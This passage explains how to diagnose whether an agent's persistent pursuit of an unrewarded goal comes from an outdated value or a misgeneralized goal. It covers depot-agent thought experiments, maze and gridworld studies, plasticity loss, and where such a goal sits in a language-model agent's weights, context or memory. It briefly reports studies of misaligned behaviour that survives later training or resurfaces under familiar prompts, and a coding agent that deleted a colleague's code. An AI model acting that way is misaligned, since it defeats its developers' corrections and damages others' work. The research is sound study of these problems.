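A fresh copy usually can't learn from the original agent's stored trips because, as Igl and colleagues explain, current methods need data close to what the learning agent's own behaviour would produce. The investigator therefore needs working sites or a simulator, and the copy's experience will differ from the original's. If the copy visits B more often in its first week, that alone could explain a different choice later. Counting each agent's visits to both depots shows such differences.

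### When history matters without an outdated value

If the original agent behaves differently from a fresh copy, its training history matters, but an outdated value is only one possible explanation. Igl and colleagues trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through a dataset. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the training data, for example by giving the images wrong labels and gradually correcting them. They used the full dataset with correct labels for the last 1,500. Afterward, the classifier was almost as accurate on its training images as one trained on correct data throughout, but considerably less accurate on new images.

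Everything this classifier had learned about its training images was up to date, but its early experience had left it with internal features that worked less well on unfamiliar images. A depot agent with similar damage might do worse than a fresh copy at new sites even if payments had never changed. Testing at the original sites should distinguish this damage from an outdated value, because the damaged agent still makes the right choice there under today's payments and version S doesn't.

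Igl and colleagues also found a way to remove much of the damage. They periodically replaced the agent with a new network trained to imitate its choices and value estimates on current training data, and this improved results in game levels that the agent had never seen. An investigator could use imitation as a control. A new network that imitates version S at the original sites copies the outdated value too. If the fault disappears in the new network, the old network's internal features are the likelier cause. (Igl and colleagues also trained the new network on rewards, which an investigator would have to leave out here.)

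### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues compared fresh agents in their game Monster Gridworld, where each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. They trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested all of them on 200-step episodes.

Only the agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone. The agents trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically to each other. Once no monsters were left, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

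Lack of practice doesn't explain the difference between agents trained on short episodes and those trained on long ones. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, each for at least 3 billion steps, when performance had levelled off. In 3 billion steps, an agent with 25-step episodes plays 120 million of them, eight times as many as an agent with 200-step episodes. But hardly any of those short episodes continued after the monsters were gone.

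The agents trained on longer episodes made the right choice with frozen weights, which supports the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization. They could see the whole grid, including whether it still had monsters, and a fixed rule based on that was enough. An outdated value may still seem plausible because a shield is useful early in an episode and useless later, but the agents didn't need to revise any stored value to handle that change.

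The 25-step agents had adopted the proxy only partly, since they collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would. A test that recorded only whether an agent had misgeneralized would have missed this.

Shah and colleagues trained new agents on longer episodes instead of retraining the 25-step agents. Their experiment shows that broader training data prevents the fault, but not how quickly an agent that already has the fault would recover.

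### How far a correction spreads

To find out what an agent learns from a correction, the investigator can retrain it in one set of discriminating situations and test it in another. Suppose version M retrains at sites where the parcel lies at C, and the investigator then tests it at sites where the parcel lies at D. It might respond in any of these ways:

- It drives to D, so it has probably learned to follow the parcel.
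- It drives to C, so it has replaced one favourite place with another.
- It drives to A, so it has learned the retraining sites as exceptions and kept its old goal elsewhere.

In published experiments, agents generalized much further from limited variety in training in some environments than in others. When Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to reach coins placed anywhere in the level. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a small amount of variety in the cheese's position was not enough for agents to learn to reach cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

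Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped how far the correction spread within a single maze. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in 122 places, and recorded how well a trained agent did with each. Agents trained with more discriminating mazes succeeded with more of the cheese positions. The maps show where the correction failed, which an average score would not. However, they cover only one of the eight agents trained under each condition, so they may not be typical.

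In all three studies, the agents met the varied situations from the start of training. An agent that has already spent a long time pursuing a proxy may be harder to correct.

A correction that spreads widely doesn't by itself identify the original fault. If version S stores one number for A, nine unrewarded visits at one original site correct its choices at all the original sites. How retraining affects old performance is more informative. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) uses this comparison for language-processing models. It describes training a model briefly on examples that it gets wrong, then testing it on other examples of the same kind and on its original test set. If the model improves on the difficult examples and keeps its original score, its first training data probably lacked variety. If it doesn't improve, the model itself has a weakness. If its original score falls, the new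 examples may contradict the old ones.

The investigator can make a similar comparison with the depot agent by scoring it at the original sites under the old payment rule. After version S learns today's payments, it drives to B and its score falls from 10 to 4 per trip, because the new lesson contradicts the old one. After version M learns to follow parcels, it still scores 10, because the new lesson adds to the old one. An agent that can't learn either lesson fails both before and after retraining.

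A falling score can also mean that the agent has forgotten its earlier training. If version M retrains only at sites with the parcel at C, it may drive to C at every site. The investigator should therefore mix original sites with the parcel at A into the retraining.

This test needs a control group that makes the same number of extra trips at ordinary sites, because more training might help wherever the parcel lies. That effect is probably small, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made agents in their game with cheese and a dish only slightly less prone to misgeneralize. The investigator should also check that the reward code scores the unusual sites correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in such rare cases, but warn that real reward functions may be wrong there.

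### Agents that can no longer learn

Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, because an agent may remember its old task well and still be unable to learn another. In the depot agent, loss of plasticity could make an outdated value look like a misgeneralized goal, because Q(A) would stay near 10 even after many unrewarded visits.

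Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, the actor-critic method that Langosco and colleagues used. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction of the floor, so the robot had to adjust its walk. It did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the units in its network had become inactive. An agent can therefore lose the ability to learn even if its environment hasn't changed.

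In a separate experiment, Dohare and colleagues used new networks to measure the loss. They taught an image classifier five classes of object, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The older network was more accurate at first, so its earlier training helped. After 40 classes its accuracy began to fall, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the new one.

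Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The larger models initially got better at it, probably because knowing other languages helped. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity in models trained on a constant mixture of languages.

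The Vietnamese lessons suggest a control for the depot agent. The investigator teaches a copy of the agent something unrelated to A, such as which of two new charging points gives more reward, and compares its progress with a fresh copy's. If the fresh copy needs 20 trips and the old agent needs 400, the old agent's unchanged value for A is weak evidence for either explanation. *AltNet* (2025) explains that nobody has identified the precise cause of plasticity loss, so researchers usually infer it from poor performance. The control task has to be unrelated to A because poor performance at A is what the investigator is trying to explain.

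Another test is to restore the agent's ability to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) introduces a way to increase a network's plasticity. If a stuck agent starts to improve after this change, its network had been limiting its learning. A version S agent with this problem should start to lower its estimate of A. Version M should keep its estimate at 10, because it still has no error to learn from at the original sites.

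Training time does not reliably indicate whether an agent has lost plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training in three simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable value learning, which can also keep an agent from correcting its estimates. Experiments with sudden changes may exaggerate the risk of plasticity loss, however. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that gradual change largely avoids the loss, so an agent whose work has changed slowly may still learn well.

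### Visits, old data and learning rates

A healthy agent may also fail to correct its value because retraining gives it too little relevant experience. Investigators should count visits to the thing whose value is outdated, not just training steps. If only five of 1,000 trips go to A, Q(A) is still 5.90 at the end. Longer routes also need more visits.

Old data in a replay buffer can keep the outdated value high, but emptying the whole buffer makes the agent forget other things. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* proposes a more selective method, in which each new experience replaces the oldest experience from a similar situation. An unrewarded trip to A would replace an old rewarded trip to A and leave the records of B unchanged. In the paper's experiments, this substantially improved how well several planning agents adapted to a local change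 in reward. An investigator could retrain one copy of the agent with its full buffer and another without its old trips to A. If only the second copy stops pursuing A, the stored data was maintaining the outdated value.

Developers often lower the learning rate as training goes on, and a copy that resumes at the final rate may barely change. With α = 0.001, version S needs 916 unpaid visits before it prefers B, compared with nine at α = 0.1. The effective rate can fall even if the setting stays the same. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) explains that as a network's weights grow, each update changes them proportionally less, and reports that raising the learning rate can restore much of the network's ability to learn. Retrained copies and fresh copies should therefore use the same schedule. Since a high rate can also disrupt good behaviour, the investigator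 should run some copies at that rate in a task whose payments have not changed.

### How many copies are enough

Training results vary a great deal by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one method that differed only in their random seeds. Five of the runs differed so much from the other five that a standard test gave p = 0.0016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing average scores from five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs based on the error rates a researcher will accept.

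The depot agent's result is simpler than a game score, because each copy either goes to A or doesn't. Suppose four of five copies trained under the old payments go to A, and one of five trained under today's payments does. If the payments made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 21% of the time. With ten copies in each group, a split at least as uneven as eight against two would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

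Even if ten fresh copies all choose B, the true share that would choose A could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With thirty copies, the limit falls to about 10%. Ten copies per group is therefore a reasonable minimum when the expected difference is large, and thirty is better when a minority of agents might learn the other goal. These numbers come from the arithmetic of yes-or-no results, not from an established standard for this diagnosis. In published work, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length in Monster Gridworld, and Dohare and colleagues used 30 to 100 runs for each result.

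Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of their ten agents before averaging. In a diagnosis, the investigator should keep them all, because even one agent in ten learning a different goal is evidence that the training data was consistent with more than one goal.

| Agents | Training | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | Original sites, today's payments | Whether new experience lowers the value of A |
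| Copies of the original | Original sites, with the payment for A set to 0 | Whether the agent can still unlearn A |
| Copies of the original | An unrelated task | Whether the agent learns as fast as a fresh copy |
| Copies of the original | Some sites with the parcel at C, mixed with original sites | Whether the agent then finds parcels at D |
| Copies of the original | The same number of trips at original sites only | Whether extra training alone has the same effect |
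| Fresh copies | Original sites, today's payments | Whether the behaviour appears without the old history |
| Fresh copies | Original sites, old payments | Whether the old training produces the behaviour again |

Retraining ten copies of the original agent shows how reliably that agent responds, but the copies all share one history, so they are not ten independent agents. To find out whether the old training usually leads to the same behaviour, researchers need to put new agents through it.

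Training a depot agent seventy times in a simulator costs little. Dohare and colleagues point out that training a large language model from scratch even once can cost millions of dollars. The investigator might then have to start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developers saved before the suspect training began. The checkpoint keeps the effects of all earlier training, so if an agent retrained from it goes wrong in the same way, the cause could still be an older value.

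## When an old goal survives training on a new one

Developers often train a system in several stages, each with its own reward. A goal from an early stage can then have both faults, because it is outdated and the later training never ruled it out. The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young, who systematically varied the training history of maze agents and derived a formula for how each stage changes what an agent pursues.

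### One object, then another

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. Within a stage, the maze changed every episode but the kind of goal object stayed the same.

Brown and Young used 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents trained in two stages, for a total of 108. For a later analysis they trained more agents, many in mazes that also held a distractor (an object with no effect on the reward), which brought the total to 298.

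To find out what an agent would pursue, researchers put two objects in a maze and counted how often it reached each one first over 100 episodes. They repeated this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 12 of which had never been a goal in training.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. An agent might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to plusses, and plusses to crosses. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, like a chess rating. They fitted an agent's scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near-ties. The preferences were therefore consistent enough to investigate where they came from.

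Features of the first goal kept their value for an agent trained to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross. It still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also come to value crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a certain feature. Loss of plasticity had not kept the agents from learning their new goals, since reward in Brown and Young's training curves often dropped when the goal changed but recovered quickly.

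### What the first stage adds to a prediction

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their model describes each agent, whose network has 4.8 million weights, by ten numbers and simulates how those numbers change during training. They measured the model's error as the gap between predicted and observed choices.

| What the model takes into account | Average gap |
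|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.1513 |
| Both stages, but not their order | 0.1534 |
| Only the last stage | 0.2041 |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.3679 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions clearly worse. The full model also predicted two-stage agents better than the last-stage model did when Brown and Young fitted both only to single-stage agents (0.1851 against 0.2644).

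Ignoring the order, however, made little difference. The experiment is strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but much weaker evidence that when the agent learned them matters. So an investigator who sees an agent pursue two goals still needs the training record to tell which it learned first.

### The projection formula

If a stage has no distractor and training runs until the agent's values settle, the model reduces to one formula:

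w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here w₀ lists the agent's latent values before the stage, and w lists them afterwards. The list φ describes the goal object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The saliency matrix S describes how easily the network learns about each feature and how much that learning spills over to other features. The goal's value before the stage is φ·Sw₀, and training stops raising this value when it reaches the target, 1/τ.

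The formula therefore calculates how far the goal object's value falls short of its target and changes w just enough to close the gap. Many lists of values would give the object that target value, and training moves w to the nearest one. Geometrically, this is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

The arithmetic is simplest if S is the identity matrix, so that the network learns about all features equally well and learning about one doesn't change the value of another. An object's value is then the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training adds half of any shortfall to each. All values start at 0, and the target is 2.

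Training on a blue diamond starts with a shortfall of 2, so the values of blue and diamond each rise to 1. If the next goal is a red cross, its value also starts at 0, and red and cross each rise to 1. Both objects are now worth 2, so an agent that finds them in the same maze should choose each equally often.

Suppose the next goal is a blue cross instead. It is already worth 1 because it is blue, so the shortfall is only 1, and blue and cross each gain 0.5.

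| Training so far | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of the blue diamond | Value of the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then blue cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

After training on the blue cross, the agent values the blue diamond, its old goal, more than the cross, and more than it did when the diamond was the goal. When the agent goes to one of the two, it should choose the diamond 62% of the time.

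This happened because the second stage contained no blue diamonds. The agent never missed a reward by going to one, so nothing lowered the value of diamonds. Meanwhile, every blue cross it reached made blue more valuable.

The value of the cross shape ends at 0.5, although training on the blue cross alone would have raised it to 1. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young also saw the effect in their agents. They trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its value for red had grown. They used no blue goals in the second stage because they expected blue and red to behave alike. Reversing the two stages in the worked example swaps the values of the two shapes, and order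 also mattered in the experiment when the goals shared a feature.

Real networks learn about some features more readily than others. The agents learned most readily about crosses and least readily about black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the formula gives the blue diamond a value of about 1.2 after training on the red cross, compared with 1.4 for the red cross. In this case, spillover from the second stage lowers the old goal's value only slightly.

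### Bringing the old object back

The result changes if the second stage includes the blue diamond as a distractor. Brown and Young derived the direction in which training then pushes the values:

k × [(1 − P(new)) Sᵀφ(new) − P(old) Sᵀφ(old)]

P(new) and P(old) are the agent's chances of choosing the new object and the old one. The multiplier k is P(new) × (1 + τ ln((1 − P(new)) / P(new))). The first term inside the brackets raises the features of the new goal, and the second lowers the features of the old one.

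For the agent that values the blue diamond and the red cross at 2 each, τ = 0.5. In the model, each object has a weight of e raised to its value, and reaching neither has a weight of 1. The chance of choosing an object is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Since e² is about 7.39, each object has a chance of 7.39 / 15.78, or 47%, and k is about 0.50.

One gradient step of size 1 therefore adds about 0.265 each to red and cross, and subtracts about 0.233 each from blue and diamond. The red cross rises from 2 to 2.53, and the blue diamond falls from 2 to 1.53. The agent's chance of choosing the red cross increases from 47% to 69%.

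The blue diamond loses value because choosing it now reduces the agent's reward. In the model, an agent that chooses the distractor fails to reach the goal. In the actual mazes, each step of a detour reduced the reward by 0.1.

Training stops changing the values once the agent chooses the red cross 88% of the time, and by then the blue diamond is still worth almost 1. The agent would choose the diamond on about 9% of trips with both objects present, but more than 70% of the time in a maze with a blue diamond and no red cross. An investigator who tested the agent only in mazes with both objects would therefore overestimate how much it had unlearned. These figures are calculated from the formula with illustrative numbers, not measured.

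When a distractor shares a feature with the goal, training mainly changes how the agent responds to the features that differ. If the goal is a blue cross and the distractor is a blue diamond, their opposing effects on the agent's response to blue nearly cancel, so the agent has to learn to tell them apart by shape.

### Why both diagnoses are right

Suppose that the agent trained on the blue diamond and then on the red cross now meets both objects, and only the red cross earns a reward. It goes to the blue diamond. The two crossed questions that separated versions S and M give a different answer for each stage of its training:

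| Stage used as "training" | Would going to the blue diamond today have paid under that stage's reward? | Does the agent's behaviour still pay in that stage's mazes? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | Yes | No | Stale value |
| Red cross | No | Yes | Goal misgeneralization |

The agent's preference was right in the blue-diamond stage, but blue diamonds are no longer rewarded. The red-cross stage also did not distinguish "go to red crosses" from "go to red crosses and blue diamonds". It had no blue diamonds, so both goals earned exactly the same reward. The reward was correct in both stages, so a faulty reward is not needed to explain the result.

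The agent's strong preference for blue diamonds depends on both stages of its training. It would not have developed that preference without the blue-diamond stage, and it would have lost much of it if the red-cross stage had included unrewarded blue diamonds.

Such a case could mislead an investigator. Suppose the depot agent trained first on parcels, then on letters at sites with no parcels. At a new site with both, it fetches the parcel, even though parcels no longer earn reward. A fresh copy trained only on letters ignores parcels, which suggests an outdated value. But training the original agent further at the letter-only sites doesn't remove its interest in parcels, which suggests misgeneralization. Both results are accurate, and the investigator can reconcile them by going through the training record one stage at a time. The most important entry is a later stage in which the agent met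 parcels that earned no reward.

Brown and Young trained the maze agents with PPO and scored them by what they chose. They did not analyse the critic's estimates, so the scores may not match any stored value. They recommend testing methods that store a value for each action, which would show more directly whether a learned value is outdated.

The diagnosis also depends on what the developers meant the second stage to do, because the same training could be meant to replace the old goal or to add a new one. If they wanted the agent to pursue red crosses as well as blue diamonds, it is doing what they intended.

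The experiment has other limits. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. That is reasonable for averages but not for a single agent, such as the one trained on the blue diamond and the red cross. They used one algorithm and one network design in toy mazes, with at most two stages. Their formula assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may fail for more complicated goals.

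### Similar results in language models

No known study repeats the maze experiment with more seeds or another algorithm, but researchers have found similar persistence in language models.

The closest parallel is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better (preference optimization). The researchers asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and measured whether each answer took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on the issue. Fine-tuning largely set these stances, and preference optimization on two popular datasets barely changed them.

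Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the better and worse answers in the preference data differed mostly in style and hardly at all in the values they expressed. This resembles a second stage without blue diamonds. To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. With this data, an algorithm called DPO could shift the models' stances considerably. It raised one model's average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were marked as better. PPO still changed almost nothing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to their version of PPO penalizing movement away from the earlier model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. An old value can therefore survive because the algorithm restricts change, even when the data contradicts that value.

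Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) also found that contrast was not always enough. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer typical Democratic or Republican survey answers to different degrees, then trained them further on mixtures of both. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture made every copy neutral. DPO on an even mixture left the copies close to their original preferences, and a copy with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to change.

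The old preference also affected how models responded to more training. Liu and colleagues took copies that had ended with a clear preference and trained them on the opposite answers. Among copies that had already been trained in two stages, this flipped an average of 35–37% of answers if the second stage had reversed the original preference, but 20–26% if both stages had agreed. Testing only the models' current preferences would miss this difference.

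Results from larger models and earlier stages of training also suggest, though less directly, that what a model learns early can survive later training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored very similarly on safety tests to versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team limits its conclusion to Gemini, and the comparison doesn't show that any later stage rewarded a conflicting goal. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time after later training, compared with 34% for models with ordinary pretraining text and the same later training.

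Other experiments conflict with the simplest form of the projection formula, in which training on unrelated features leaves old values untouched. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless training eroded a behaviour researchers had previously taught a model, even though the new training was unrelated to that behaviour. The comparison used a single seed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a 20-billion-parameter model to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. After further reinforcement learning, the preference for the cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the new training did not reward the opposite.

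Spillover between features could produce such results, but this explanation is a guess because nobody has fitted a saliency matrix to these models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines values taught between pretraining and later training, and describes the evidence on their persistence as mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that a small share of conflicting data can erase these values.

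An old behaviour can also persist when it seems to have gone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless follow-up training nearly eliminated a model's earlier bad behaviour on standard tests, but the behaviour still appeared occasionally when prompts resembled the original training. A test for a surviving goal should therefore include situations like those in which the agent first learned it.

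## Language-model agents: weights, context and memory

An old goal can remain in a language model's weights after further training, but an agent can also have one stored in text. A language-model agent is a language model with software tools that let it act as well as write. Suppose such an agent now dispatches the delivery van. For each trip, it reads a description of the site, writes the name of a depot, and then reads what the trip earned. Months after payments for parcels ended, it still sends the van to depot A.

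Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out what would count as evidence that an AI system shares a psychiatric process with people. They begin with where a change in the system can sit. Unless someone intervenes inside the model, each reply depends on the weights, on the context (all the text the model reads before it replies) and on a random draw among the options these leave open. The dispatcher's preference for A must therefore come from one or more of these places:

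- the current conversation, which contains its earlier trips and their earnings
- notes and memory files, which the surrounding software loads at every start and which the model may have written itself
- the weights, which only further training or direct editing changes.

Memory files affect new conversations because the model reads the same text again, which is easy to mistake for learning. The system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before every conversation, works the same way, so the investigator should check it too.

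### Finding where the preference is

The investigator can remove one possible source at a time:

1. Count how often the agent chooses A in the current conversation. This takes repeated runs, because the model draws its words partly at random.
2. Start a new conversation and keep the memory files.
3. Start another without the memory files.
4. Give the same start to an identical copy that lacks the suspect history, such as a checkpoint from before the agent's training as a dispatcher.
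5. Tell the original agent plainly that parcels no longer pay, and check separately that it has understood.

If only one source holds the preference, the first four steps give these results:

| Does the agent still prefer A? | Conversation holds the preference | Memory file holds it | Weights hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the current conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a new conversation with the memory files | No | Yes | Yes |
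| In a new conversation without the memory files | No | No | Yes |
| In a copy from before the suspect training | No | No | No |

A preference can also be stored in both the weights and the notes. If training taught the dispatcher to prefer A and it then wrote "A pays best" in its notes, removing the notes changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that they were harmless. Giving the notes to the untrained copy would show whether they alone are enough to make it send the van to A.

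An agent without its notes may no longer know that depot B exists, so every test should list both depots. Deleting text also shortens the context and moves the text after it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured the effect of an instruction by replacing it with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Deleting the instruction instead gave a different result in four of ten comparisons.

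Finding the source doesn't settle which explanation is right, because notes and weights can each hold either an outdated value or a misgeneralized goal. A note that parcels at A pay 10 was correct until payments ended, so it is outdated. A note to go to A at every site is a misgeneralized goal, because it was never correct for sites where A is empty, even if the agent had only seen sites where A was full.

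### Stating the change and checking that the agent understood

The wording of the notice matters because naming the old behaviour can encourage it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model an accurate list of the rules currently in force in a conversation, and it still followed about 15% of the rules the user had withdrawn. When the list also included the withdrawn rules, under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the share rose to 38%. But Zhu found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawal reduced such lapses in another model of similar size. An investigator should therefore try at least two notices on separate copies of the agent, one saying that parcels at A no longer pay and one giving only the current payment at each depot.

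Another copy of the agent should answer the questions about understanding, because asking them can change the behaviour under test. When Varshney and Yadav asked an untrained model to write down the current rules before each answer, it followed 59% of them, compared with 79% when it wasn't asked. It also followed more of the withdrawn rules.

To check whether the agent understood the notice, the investigator could ask a question that requires the new fact but doesn't involve the old preference, such as what three parcels from A would earn today. An agent that answers zero has understood the notice. If an identical copy with the same notice still drives to A, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

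### Identical copies

If the agent and an identical copy without the suspect history behave differently, and the difference persists over repeated runs, it must come from that history. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, the comparison doesn't show which part of the history was responsible.

Schulz (2026) used this method in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* to test whether a history of rewards affects later learning. Pairs of copies of a small language model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 training updates, Schulz cleared the conversation, reset the training procedure's running statistics, and trained both copies on a new task.

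The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, with an average advantage of 4.02 percentage points in expected reward. They had started behind on two of the four possible targets, so testing their answers before the new training would not have revealed the advantage. In a second experiment, both copies received the same prewritten answers during the first stage, and the copies whose rewards depended on those answers again learned faster.

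Past rewards can therefore change the weights in ways that persist in new conversations. But Schulz didn't test whether the model kept making a previously rewarded choice after it became worthless, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate an outdated value.

Researchers can also give two copies of an agent the same history and change the situation for only one. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents partway through a task and continued each from that point twice, once unchanged and once after a change to the code, tools, goal or available evidence. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 17 systems, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. When the change made earlier evidence outdated, no system succeeded in both continuations.

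This design shows that the change caused the drop, but not that the agents were still pursuing an old goal. One agent passed all 39 original tests but failed because it had deleted a colleague's new code, a mistake an agent can make even with the right goal and an accurate memory.

### The told copy

A language model has read many descriptions of people who keep doing what used to be rewarded. Training could produce similar behaviour in the model, but so could reading an account of that training. To separate the two effects, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model from before the suspect training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. The told copy is not trained on this material, which stays in its context during the test.

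For the dispatcher, the told copy would read records of two thousand trips on which parcels at A paid 10. The trained agent and the told copy would then both read that parcels no longer pay. If the told copy also chooses A, reading the records is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment can't show that training added anything. If the told copy chooses B while the trained agent chooses A, training had an effect that reading the records did not.

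The second conclusion requires evidence that the told copy can use such records. A small model might choose B only because it handles long texts poorly. The investigator should first give it similar records for an unrelated choice and check that they affect its answer. Even then, reading records may affect the model differently from training on them, so Schulz and Scheuber treat a told copy that lacks the behaviour as limited evidence.

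The investigator also can't use the told copy to distinguish an outdated value from a misgeneralized goal. The copy helps show that training left something in the weights, but the investigator still has to find out what.

Schulz and Scheuber found no published experiment of this kind that included a told copy. They examined 43 studies, including Schulz's own experiment, that described AI systems in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. Most of these studies did include an identical copy without the relevant history.

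### A proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber also describe how researchers could adapt the devaluation test to a language-model agent, but they have not run the adapted test. They designed it to compare two theories of compulsion, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. One theory attributes compulsion to weak goal-directed control and the other to excessively strong habits.

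The agent would first earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy would train for much longer. Researchers would then make an outcome worthless. They could announce this to the agent, or they could silently stop rewarding the outcome during a separate phase. The agent would then choose without feedback.

An announcement that the reward has been removed is in the agent's context, where the agent can read it. Removing the reward silently can alter the agent's weights if it is still training during the separate phase. If its weights are frozen, the agent has to work out the change from rewards recorded in its context, and clearing the conversation would erase that record.

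Researchers would also test whether the agent knew which response earned which outcome, and finally switch off the internal pathway that links a cue directly to a response. The first two rows of the table give Schulz and Scheuber's predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome. The third row is inferred from the definition of goal misgeneralization.

| Explanation | When does the agent keep responding? | Does it know what each response earns? | What happens when researchers switch off the cue-to-response pathway? |
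|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Its knowledge is impaired | It keeps responding |
| Excessive habit | Only after long training | Yes | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |
| Misgeneralized goal | After brief and long training alike, if neither included discriminating situations | Yes | It keeps responding, because its goal doesn't depend on that pathway |

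As the third row shows, this experiment would not distinguish the two explanations. An agent that planned its actions but had an outdated value for the outcome itself could give the same results as an agent with a misgeneralized goal, so the investigator would still need the test in the original situations.

The internal test, which switches off a pathway in the model, is the most informative part of the design for Schulz and Scheuber's question. Published text about habits describes persistence after long practice, so a model could reproduce that pattern from its training text. Switching off a pathway leaves that text unchanged, so a different response must come from the change inside the model. But the test requires separating the pathway from the rest of the network, which is rarely possible in current language models.

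### Why a verbal answer is weak evidence

Asking the dispatcher why it keeps choosing A is the simplest test, but the answer may not reveal the real cause. The dispatcher might say it has formed a habit, because people often explain such behaviour that way and the model learned from their writing. That answer would sound just as convincing if the cause were a line in a memory file.

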